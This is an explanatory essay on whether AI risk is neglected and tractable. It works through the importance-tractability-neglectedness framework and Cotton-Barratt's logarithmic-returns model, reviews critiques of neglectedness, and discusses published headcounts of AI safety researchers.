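# Is AI Risk Neglected and Tractable? What the Terms Mean and What the Evidence Shows

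## What do "neglected" and "tractable" mean when problems are compared?

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm. This could happen because people lose control of AI systems, someone misuses them, or institutions break down under their effects. AI safety work is research, policy work and advocacy meant mainly to lower that chance. Most work on AI is meant to make the systems more powerful or useful, and people in the field call it capabilities work.

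Whether AI risk is "neglected" and "tractable" is a practical question for foundations and career advisers. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has distributed more than $4 billion across many causes. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it began funding AI safety work in 2015. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do good with their careers. In its career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the risks of advanced AI at the top of the list, with loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power as the main examples.

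Both organisations compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, a method called the ITN framework. Roughly, a problem deserves the next dollar or worker if solving it would do a lot of good, extra effort would make progress, and few resources already go to it. Importance is also called "scale", and 80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability".

### From a checklist to a formula

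The framework grew out of a complaint published in 2012 by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. According to GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection*, most major foundations choose their broad causes "from the heart" and start to think critically only afterwards. GiveWell offered a first list of what makes a good cause: a large gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be, a lack of customers or voters who would bring the change about anyway, and a shortage of other strong philanthropists. But it also counted excellent results from a field's existing funders as a reason to join them.

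GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky soon shortened the list. *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (Karnofsky, 2012) proposed choosing causes by their "potential impact" and by underinvestment from other philanthropists. His team had looked at what 82 foundations worked on. Climate change was moderately popular. Two foundations worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one worked on biological threats, and none worked on any other global catastrophic risk, including AI.

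GiveWell Labs, the project behind these posts, later became Open Philanthropy. A year later, in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) moved the comparison from single charities to whole causes, and looked for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money for their importance and tractability. In May 2014, his *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* listed importance, tractability and "crowdedness" under separate headings. He thought GiveWell could do little more than tell apart enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant policy areas. On tractability, he felt able to identify causes with an open window of opportunity and causes stuck in a stalemate, with everything else in between. He also warned that the criteria overlap, because judging how much good a victory would do requires some idea of which victories are possible.

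In December 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, published a formula that matched the informal checklist. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) estimates the value of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In its simplest model, the benefit of an extra dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the total investment so far, and k is a constant that sets how readily investment turns into a chance of success. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness, and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce these criteria and took the match as some evidence that they were sound. The k term was probably the more useful result, because people could already imagine measuring scale and neglectedness, but it had not been at all clear how to put a number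 on tractability.

80,000 Hours then worked with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute to build a scoring system based on this work, and published it in 2016, according to the EA Forum entry *ITN framework*.

Coefficient Giving publicly describes its criteria in the looser form, as questions to weigh, and its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) illustrates them with lead poisoning. Lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet it received only about $10–15 million in philanthropic funding annually before the foundation launched a dedicated fund in 2024. There was also evidence that the problem was tractable, because a follow-up study found blood lead levels down by roughly 30% after authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric. The foundation now gives more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, because a field that looks hopeless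 in its second year may become tractable by its fifth.

### Everyday words with technical meanings

In the ITN framework, calling a problem "neglected" means only that few resources go to it. In ordinary speech the word also implies that someone ought to be doing more, as with a neglected child. Cotton-Barratt called the term ambiguous for this reason in the talk *Prospecting for Gold* (2016) and preferred "uncrowdedness". A problem can be uncrowded because it doesn't merit more resources. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and treats neglect as a good sign only where other people have bad reasons for staying away, such as that the people who would benefit are not yet born and have no vote.

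Some funders also call a problem neglected when it receives little money for its size. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria*, its biomedical team often calls a disease neglected when spending is small relative to the ill health it causes. Tuberculosis fits that description. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding. This measure is reasonable, but it already includes scale. If a funder scores tuberculosis highly for neglect in this sense and then multiplies by a score for scale, the deaths are counted twice.

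Even sympathetic explanations can define neglectedness as marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar or worker as opposed to the average of all so far. *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, defines it as how much good an additional person would do by working on the problem. But the three criteria together are supposed to give the marginal value, so it can't also be one of the three.

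"Tractable" also has both an everyday and a technical meaning. In everyday use, a problem is tractable if it can be solved at all. In the technical sense, tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. A perpetual motion machine is intractable in both senses, since no effort gets anyone closer to building one, but the two meanings can differ for other problems. AI risk can be called tractable even if it can't be driven to zero, as long as a lot more work would reduce it by a fair share. And a problem that is certain to be solved, on a timetable that extra money can't shorten, has almost no tractability in the technical sense.

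The rate is also an average over possible outcomes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. The organisation acknowledges that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally, but calls the rule a good approximation. A research programme that will probably fail can therefore still count as tractable work if success would solve enough of the problem.

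The word "priority" is also ambiguous. Cotton-Barratt separates the question of how much the world should spend on a problem in total from the question of where the next bit of spending would do the most good. Climate change might rank near the top on the first question and well down on the second, because so much money already goes to it. The ITN framework is designed for the second question, so calling AI risk more neglected than climate change does not mean that the world should spend more in total on AI risk than on climate change.

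### The three ratios

In the formal version each criterion is a ratio:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done ÷ extra dollar, which is the marginal value. Cotton-Barratt himself calls the algebra trivial, but it splits a quantity that nobody can measure into parts that people can at least discuss one at a time. If $50 million a year goes to a problem, one more dollar is an increase of one fifty-millionth, so neglectedness, the third ratio, is the inverse of the money already going to it.

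Some made-up figures show how the parts work together. Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, in whatever unit the donor cares about, so each 1% of the problem is worth 10 units. People spend $50 million a year on it, and doubling that would solve 5% of the problem, so each 1% rise in spending solves about 0.05%. An extra $1 million raises spending by 2% and solves about 0.1% of the problem, which is worth 1 unit.

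If spending were instead $1 billion a year and nothing else changed, the same $1 million would increase it by only 0.1%. It would solve 0.005% of the problem and buy 0.05 units, a twentieth as much as before.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that a doubling from $1 billion solves as much as a doubling from $50 million, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. It also simplifies by spreading the 5% evenly over the doubling. Under strictly logarithmic returns, earlier dollars achieve more than later ones, so the first million would buy about 1.4 units in the uncrowded case and 0.07 in the crowded one. The ratio between the two cases would still be roughly twenty to one.

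### Scores on a logarithmic scale

Problems differ so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours works with scores. Two extra points on any criterion mean a factor of ten. Because the scores are logarithms, a user adds them where the ratios would have to be multiplied. These are the rows that matter most for a small field:

| Direct spending per year | Full-time staff | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
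| $10 million | 100 | 8 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 6 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 4 |

| Share of the problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve | Solvability score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 100% | 8 |

If money and staff point to different rows, the lower score counts, since that is where most of the resources are. (80,000 Hours illustrates this rule with a problem that receives $10 billion a year, and gives it a 4. In its own table $10 billion scores 2, which is what the factor-of-ten rule requires.)

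The made-up problem, with spending of $50 million, falls between the rows and scores about 6.6, against 4 for $1 billion. The 2.6-point gap reflects the twentyfold difference in spending. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a comparison only when two problems' total scores differ by 4 points or more, which is a factor of a hundred. It treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call. By that standard, a problem with a twentieth of another's funding, but otherwise identical to it, does not clearly rank higher.

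A problem's total score can be converted back into an estimate of what one more worker would achieve. 80,000 Hours gives a problem 16 points for scale if fully solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 10%. If the problem also gets 8 points for having a staff of 100 and 4 because doubling that staff would solve 1% of it, the total is 28. One more worker increases the staff by 1% and solves 0.01% of the problem, which cuts extinction risk by 0.001% in a year. 80,000 Hours lists the same figure for a score of 28 but advises against relying on such absolute numbers. It also thinks the true differences between problems are smaller than the scores imply, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. Taken at face value, the scores make some problems 10,000 times better to work on than others.

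For career advice, 80,000 Hours also lets a person add as many as 4 points for personal fit, enough to outweigh a hundredfold difference between problems.

### Direct and indirect effort

Measuring the resources devoted to a problem requires deciding whose work to count. 80,000 Hours calls work "direct" when a group deliberately tries to solve the problem, and "indirect" when people help to solve it while pursuing something else. For example, few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but a great deal of ordinary biomedical research answers related questions, and most of the progress probably comes from that research. Similarly, a company that works to make its chatbot follow instructions reliably, because customers will pay for that, may also be helping to reduce AI risk.

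80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of the neglectedness score because it is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for usefulness. This makes a problem seem more neglected than it is. The solvability score corrects for this, because doubling direct effort will solve less of a problem if other people have already tried many of the promising approaches for their own reasons.

The earlier figures show that this works. Suppose $50 million a year goes to direct effort and $950 million to indirect effort that is just as useful, and doubling the whole $1 billion would solve 5% of the problem. Doubling only the direct effort adds 5% to the total and solves about 0.25% of the problem. An extra $1 million raises direct effort by 2%, which solves 0.005% of the problem and yields 0.05 units, the same answer as counting all $1 billion from the start.

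Mixing the two methods gives the wrong answer. Someone who counts only the $50 million but uses the 5% that applies to the whole billion gets 1 unit, which overstates the value of the extra million twentyfold. This mistake is easy to make with AI risk because a count of dedicated safety researchers and a general impression of how fast AI systems are becoming safer usually come from different sources.

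### Where the likelihood of harm comes in

Neither neglectedness nor tractability measures how likely a harm is. Neglectedness is the amount of money or number of people already devoted to a problem, and tractability is the share of the problem that more work would solve. That share could be 5% whether the risk is large or tiny.

The likelihood is counted as part of scale. For the gravest problems, 80,000 Hours measures scale by how much a full solution would reduce the risk of extinction, giving 16 points for 10%, 14 for 1% and 12 for 0.1%. Two people might agree on how much money goes to AI safety work and on how much doubling it would achieve, while one puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand. They would give the same scores for neglectedness and solvability. But if the percentages are read as percentage points, their scale scores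 would differ by 4 points, and the first person should think an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable as the second does.

The fact that hardly anyone works on a danger is not evidence that the danger is real. An imaginary threat would get the highest score for neglectedness. Low likelihood is one of the common reasons for neglect. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* advises readers looking for neglected problems to consider low-probability events, because other people may overlook them.

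The criteria are separate factors in the calculation, but the same reason may affect a person's estimates of more than one. Someone who expects disaster because controlling advanced AI looks extremely hard also has reason to expect less from each extra dollar of research into controlling it.

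## Why would a neglected problem repay extra effort?

Preferring neglected problems makes sense only if extra effort achieves less as a field fills up. If each dollar did as much as the one before, past spending wouldn't affect the value of the next dollar. The three ratios can't show that a neglected problem is a good use of money, because they multiply out to marginal value whether or not returns diminish. The formula kB/z requires a more specific assumption, that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending so far. Cotton-Barratt argues for this first for a single problem and then for a whole field.

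### One problem of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt points out that nobody can say, even to the nearest factor of ten, how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a concrete description of human values. Giving a laptop to every child is also an enormous job, but its cost is easy to estimate.

In the model, each problem has a threshold D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the whole problem, so the true curve is a single step. Since nobody knows where the step is, the expected curve is smooth, and its shape depends on which values of D look plausible. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty is that no range from X to 10X holds more than 30% of the probability. He approximates this kind of ignorance with a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling is equally likely to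 contain the answer. D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $10 billion and $20 billion. The distribution needs a lower end x, the least that could plausibly be enough, and an upper end y. Then:

- chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)
- chance that one more dollar at z brings success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

The second line is the slope of the first, and the 1/z in it is neglectedness. It appears because an extra dollar is a smaller step on a logarithmic scale when many dollars have already been spent.

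Both lines describe the view before work starts. Once people have spent z without success, and would have recognised success if it had come, D must be larger than z. Striking out the values below z and spreading the probability over the rest gives a new marginal chance:

- chance that one more dollar brings success, after z without success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose solving a problem could cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 trillion, and $5 billion has been spent so far without success. The full range spans a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings of spending. If each doubling was equally likely to bring success, each had a 6% chance at the outset. The range from $5 billion to $1 trillion spans only a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings, so the next doubling has a 13% chance.

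Oddly, failure makes the next doubling look better. This happens because the model assumes that $1 trillion is enough, so each failed attempt narrows the range of budgets that could be needed. A more cautious person might start with a 50% chance that no budget suffices. The first figure then halves to 3%. The second falls by more than half, because failure is now also evidence that the problem has no solution. If the problem was solvable, the first $5 billion had a 54% chance of solving it, so its failure cuts the chance of solvability from 50% to 32%. The next doubling then has a 32% of 13%, or about 4%, chance of success.

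| Starting belief | Value of a doubling beforehand | Value of the next doubling after $5 billion without success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion is certainly enough | 6% | 13% |
| 50% chance that no budget is enough | 3% | about 4% |

These figures are for a full doubling of spending. The k in kB/z is the marginal rate, which equals the per-doubling figure divided by ln 2 (about 0.69). If a doubling gives a 13% chance of success, k is 0.19, so the first extra 1% of spending ($50 million) adds a 0.19% chance. Spreading the 13% evenly over the doubling would give 0.13%.

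Someone who can't guess x or y can use a Pareto distribution, which has no built-in scale. After z has been spent without success, the chance that the next dollar succeeds is α/z, where α sets how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely. Fallenstein and Mennen proposed this version for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. With α at 0.19, doubling the total spent has a 12% chance of success, close to the 13% above, but this chance stays the same however much people have already spent. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people will find it easier to guess a ceiling than to guess α. He also notes that a Pareto distribution assumes the problem is certainly solvable and has a real chance of being solved at any minute.

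In both versions, 1/z explains most of the change in the next dollar's value, though not quite all of it in the log-uniform one. If only $50 million had gone into the example problem, the next dollar would be worth about 54 times as much as it is after $5 billion. The ratio is smaller than the 100-fold difference in spending because the failures have also shortened the list of remaining possibilities.

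Cotton-Barratt measures the benefit of solving a problem against what would have happened otherwise. Usually somebody would have found the solution later, so the benefit, B, is the value of having it a year sooner. If other people's budgets grow steadily and don't react to the newcomer's money, an extra dollar is worth roughly p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z)), where R is annual spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. For fusion, he assumes annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its current level. An extra dollar then returns about $22.

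Annual spending can substitute for total spending here only because the two stay proportional when spending grows steadily. If a budget grows by 25% a year, the total to date is five times the latest year's figure. If a field's budget has just jumped, its total to date is much smaller than its annual spending suggests.

### A field of many problems

The smooth curve for a single problem describes only what the person guessing expects. Cotton-Barratt makes the bolder claim that a whole field's actual progress, measured afterwards, should also rise by about the same amount with each doubling of resources. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns.

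In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt assumes a field with many one-off problems whose difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude. The paper also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable and that no one discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Suppose such a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally useful to solve. Researchers who take the easiest first will spend $10 million on the first ten solutions, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before but does the same amount of good.

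Researchers only partly know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt checked both extremes. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of resources, and returns are still roughly logarithmic. With no knowledge, they would work on everything at once, and returns diminish more slowly. He modelled the second case in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources would have halved the value of an extra unit, but it fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects that the remaining gap is an artefact, because the spreadsheet runs out of problems while real fields tend to open up new ones.

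The evidence is less tidy than the theory. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) draws on drug approvals, experience curves (how costs fall as an industry's total output grows), quality of life and the history of research. His overview of the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, claims only that a logarithm is often a reasonable first approximation.

According to The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?*, the number of new drugs approved in the US each year has been roughly constant while the number of researchers has grown. This is consistent with logarithmic returns, because the logarithm of a total that grows by the same percentage every year rises by the same amount every year. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell reports that approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold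 between 1950 and 2010. That figure has risen modestly since, partly because companies turned to rare diseases, so each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. The number of approvals is therefore an unreliable measure of benefit. Stricter trials would also raise the cost of each approval, even if the science had become no harder.

Other fields show a similar decline. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviews the dispute over slowing innovation and finds considerable agreement that, on at least one measure in the data, constant research effort does not bring constant progress.

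But all this supports diminishing returns, which is a weaker claim than logarithmic returns. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) modelled research output as a power of funding and found exponents below 1 in every field, on every measure. Excluding outliers raised the exponents, and for highly cited articles in the natural sciences and engineering, it removed the diminishing pattern. Even where the pattern holds, neglectedness matters less under a power function than under a logarithm. If output grows with the square root of funding, a hundredfold increase in funding makes the next dollar ten times less productive, compared with a hundred times less productive under a logarithm.

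Cotton-Barratt's assumption that no discovery is far more valuable than the rest may also be wrong. In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber describe research returns with a Pareto law, under which a few enormous successes can supply most of the total. Progress in such a field comes in jumps, and Cotton-Barratt advises returning to the model of a single problem.

Extra work in a crowded field can still be worthwhile if returns are logarithmic. In *How valuable is medical research?*, Max Dalton applied Cotton-Barratt's model to a field that uses about $600 billion of money and talent a year. He estimated that a year's research yields about 2 million extra years of healthy life for the people who die in any one year. Extra research also brings later discoveries forward, and under a logarithmic curve the benefit of doing so shrinks each year at the rate that funding grows.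 If funding grows by 3% a year, the total benefit is about 33 times the first year's. An extra year of healthy life therefore costs roughly $8,500, with a 90% range of $2,000 to $36,000. Britain's National Health Service will pay around $50,000, so by this estimate rich countries spend too little on medical research, even though the field is very crowded. The best direct health programmes in poor countries were cheaper still. Dalton makes clear that several of the inputs were guesses.

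### Why tractability may vary less than it seems

In kB/z, k is the hardest part to estimate, but it also can vary the least. Cotton-Barratt writes it as θ × p ÷ ln(y/z). Here p is the current chance that the problem will be solved by the time spending reaches y, so it is 32% in the cautious version of the $5 billion example, not the original 50%. The factor θ corrects for problems that nobody could solve soon at any price, such as sending people to other stars. If neither p nor θ is tiny, only the logarithm can change k much, and it grows slowly. Raising the ceiling in the example from $1 trillion to $100 trillion lowers the value of the next doubling from 13% to 7%.

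A 2022 essay on the EA Forum, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, turns this into a rule of thumb. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time the resources devoted to it double. A problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The essay argues that most problems with any possible solution are at least that tractable. For example, it argues that with a thousand times the resources available in 2022, humanity would have had far better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and large problems that easy rarely stay unsolved.

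Most problems should therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling. The essay contrasts this hundredfold range with 80,000 Hours' scores, which span eight orders of magnitude for scale and six for neglectedness. Suppose one person believes that a problem is 300 times larger than another, and a second person replies that it may be 100 times less tractable. For the reply to be right, the two problems would have to be at opposite ends of the tractability range.

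Such a claim is strong under the log-uniform model. A problem that is certainly solvable can drop to 1% per doubling only if the remaining uncertainty covers about 100 doublings, a factor of about 10^30, which is far beyond any budget. So a person who puts a problem below 1% per doubling must think that it is probably impossible, or that nobody can usefully start on it yet. In the $5 billion example, they would need to put the chance of success within $1 trillion below 8%.

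One commenter under the essay asked whether it assumes its own conclusion. It largely does, since the range follows almost directly from logarithmic returns. Another commenter imagined a researcher who will solve AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) after 20 years of work. "Solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished tomorrow" then involve the same work today and the same past effort, but their importance differs enormously, so their tractability must too. Someone replied that anyone who knows it will take 20 years is no longer ignorant of the difficulty, so the model no longer applies. That reply is fair, but it limits the rule to large, loosely defined problems such as "AI risk" and excludes specific ones such as "get this bill through committee".

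### Fixed costs, steady progress and empty fields

A reply under the same essay describes the logarithmic model as "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting guess for someone who knows nothing about how a problem is structured. Someone who knows more may expect returns to increase before they diminish, as with COVID vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have achieved almost nothing, because developing a vaccine and delivering it to billions of people has an enormous fixed cost. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

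Small early sums can still be worth a lot if they attract the later billions, and this effect may restore roughly logarithmic returns. With COVID, however, the billions were clearly coming regardless of early spending.

Other jobs have linear returns, where every dollar does as much as the last. The essay's example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard. Suppose clearing it costs $1,000. After $100 of work, doubling the effort clears another 10% of the pile, and after $400, doubling it clears another 40%. Tractability has quadrupled while neglectedness has fallen to a quarter. Their product is still correct, at 0.1% of the pile per dollar, but neither number means much by itself, and a person who looked only at neglectedness would stop before the pile was cleared.

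The same facts that make a problem neglected can also make it hard to help with. The mathematician Richard Hamming remarked that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to attack them, though any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. One commenter investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors but gave up on it after finding no organisations to fund. The commenter also cited air pollution in China, where restrictions on foreign funding might block even a brilliant project. Money can create organisations over time, but the commenter doubted that this would follow a logarithmic curve.

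### Should neglectedness count at all?

Some critics would go further and drop neglectedness as a criterion. *Against neglectedness*, another EA Forum essay, begins with two objections to the formula, neither of which weakens it much. The first is that if nobody works on a problem, the percentage increase from the first dollar is infinite and solvability is undefined. But the ratios are meant for small additions to existing effort, which is what nearly every donor and worker contributes. The second is that the percentages cancel, so including them is like multiplying and dividing by an irrelevant number. But the separate factors are easier to estimate than their product, as a reply under the essay points out.

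The essay's next objection concerns "clustered value problems", which yield almost nothing until they are completely solved. Its examples include eliminating a disease and getting "friendly AI" right. If a fixed amount of work remains before the solution, all of it is necessary, so an hour early on is worth as much as an hour at the end.

This is correct when people know roughly how much work is needed. But Cotton-Barratt's model also describes a clustered problem, since nothing is gained until spending reaches D, and it still produces 1/z. The disagreement is about which probability distribution should represent ignorance about D. Suppose D is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 trillion. Then the next billion has about a 0.1% chance of success whether it is the first billion or the sixth, and neglectedness hardly matters. But this assumption also implies a 90% chance that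 the problem costs more than $100 billion, whereas the log-uniform guess, starting from $10 million, implies a 20% chance. 90% is a lot of confidence for a problem that nobody understands, so the logarithmic version seems the better default, though it is still a choice, and the case for neglected threshold problems depends on it.

*Against neglectedness* also lists reasons why returns may not fall as a field grows. Early groundwork can reveal the best opportunities or make them usable. Larger problems have more easy parts to get through. Existing workers may also choose poorly. For example, the author counted 76 animal charities in the UK, of which only four focused on factory farming. This last reason only partly supports the author's argument. If others ignore the best opportunities, a newcomer who chooses better can still achieve a lot in a crowded field, but even people who choose at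 random will take some of the good ones, leaving fewer for newcomers.

The essay's stronger point is that a small number of people doing unusual things often solve a problem, so the match between a person and a cause could matter more than crowding does. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes points for personal fit. But those points are enough to reverse most rankings based on neglectedness, so the reply does little to answer the objection for someone choosing a career.

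John Halstead argues that the formula is redundant, because anyone who knows scale, tractability and neglectedness as 80,000 Hours defines them already knows what an extra dollar achieves and could have estimated that directly. He prefers to define tractability as the share of a problem that an extra dollar solves. Neglectedness is then one influence on tractability, alongside political opposition, incentives and the need for coordination. He also thinks that high-stakes choices need detailed cost-effectiveness estimates, which don't have to assume diminishing returns. One reader replied that for technical AI safety it is easier to guess what 10% more money would do than what $1,000 would do. In Halstead's view, both guesses need some idea of what it would take to solve the whole problem. He is right that a good direct estimate should replace the formula, but when nobody has one, the amount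 already spent is one of the few solid facts available, and the logarithmic model at least gives a reason for using it.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, keep the idea of low-hanging fruit but measure it differently. They suggest that tractability could mean how easy a problem is overall, measured as the full solution divided by the total work it would take. A second factor, "leverage", is the progress that one more unit of work would make now, divided by that average. If returns are linear, leverage is always 1, because each unit of work achieves the same amount. If returns diminish, leverage is high at first and low later.

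Suppose a field's progress followed the logarithmic curve from $10 million to $1 trillion. Its leverage would be about 1,700 at $50 million, 17 at $5 billion, and 0.17 at $500 billion. A field that already had billions could therefore still have high leverage, and MacAskill and colleagues stress that high leverage doesn't imply that little work is being done. But calculating leverage requires knowing the total work needed, which nobody knows for a problem of unknown difficulty.

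### How well AI risk fits

The technical part of AI risk, keeping control of systems more capable than people, seems at first to fit the model very well. Humanity has to solve it once, no similar problems offer a guide to its cost, and experts disagree widely about how hard it is. Organisations have also been able to put money to use for years, so the objection that there is nowhere to spend it is weaker here than it was for extreme heat.

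The model fits AI risk less well here, because success is harder to recognise. It is easy to tell whether a fusion reactor produces cheap power, but a training method that makes current AI systems behave well may fail on stronger ones, and researchers might not find out in time. Without a visible success or failure, nobody can rule out the low values of D. In the $5 billion example, the next doubling's chance of success would stay at 6%, and the model would imply a 54% chance that the first $5 billion had already paid for a solution without anyone noticing. Anyone who finds that absurd knows something about the problem that the model leaves out. The threshold may also rise, since a method that controls one generation of systems may be too weak for the next.

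Much other AI safety work has no threshold. Better monitoring, safeguards against misuse and faster reporting of accidents can each reduce the risk, and together they resemble the field of many separate problems for which Cotton-Barratt derived his law. The law would fail if one sub-problem held nearly all the difficulty or nearly all the value, because progress on the others would then be a poor guide to overall progress. The law also assumes nobody is spending money to undo the work, which is a poor assumption in politics.

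None of these curves slopes downwards, but a safety project can backfire, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous capability. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* cites Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, as saying that almost all the governance projects he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If so, doubling the money could leave the expected risk unchanged, however neglected the field is. The logarithmic argument applies to work that someone has already judged useful on balance.

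A doubling of effort is also becoming harder to define. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies AI research in general, counts human labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI models as separate inputs, weighted by their share of spending. If labour is half of spending and grows by 10%, while both kinds of computing grow by 50%, research effort grows by 30%. The paper treats the steady past progress in algorithms as a reasonable benchmark for the return to research, but does not expect the pattern to hold if AI systems begin to drive their own improvement. Safety research also uses labour and both kinds of computing, so its effort can double without more researchers when AI systems do part of the work.

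## How many people work on reducing AI risk, and how much is spent?

To rate how neglected AI risk is, we need to count the people or money already devoted to it. Published headcounts range from about 1,100 to "a few thousand", depending mostly on whether they include people outside dedicated safety organisations. Spending is somewhat easier to count, but it has grown so quickly that a 2024 total is badly out of date by late 2026.

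### Staff at safety organisations

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 600 people did technical research on AI safety in 2025 and about 500 did other safety work, such as policy research and advocacy. His 2022 figures were 300 and 100. All four figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

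McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He then made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's headcount, based on its website's team page, LinkedIn and published work. If only some of the staff worked on safety, he guessed the fraction. His largest technical entry is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50 people. His largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, also with 50. Government bodies make up about 135 of the 1,100 people, counting the UK institute's policy staff and a small US counterpart.

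Readers found both overcounts and omissions in McAleese's list. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese had listed with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI. The first version also listed one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. But an academic who works on technical safety expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounts. Many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and the list included few Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed that he had counted the staff of AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

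McAleese's figures for the big AI companies surprised people most: 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40. McAleese based the figures on the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The figures therefore leave out engineers who work on safety part-time, and a large company could have many of them.

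Some of the increase from 400 to 1,100 people in three years comes from a longer list rather than from growth. Non-technical staff apparently grew fivefold, or about 70% a year, but McAleese fitted a trend to his new data and found growth of about 30% a year. That would imply roughly 230 non-technical staff in 2022 instead of 100. For technical staff, his trend of 21% a year implies about 340 people in 2022 instead of 300.

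The trend understates growth because McAleese gave each organisation its current size for every year since its founding. This inflates the early years; for example, the model counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. A commenter who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on the gravest risks from AI, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

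Another reader noticed that McAleese tends to revise past years upwards. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his new data put the number above 100. If he keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, he is probably missing some now. The reader guessed that the true current figure could be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. That correction is probably too large, because part of the revision comes from replacing his 2022 assumption that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, and that part is no evidence that he is missing anyone today.

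### People the list leaves out

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also says 1,100 is probably an undercount, because the figure includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. It doesn't break this estimate down, so readers can't check which groups make up the difference.

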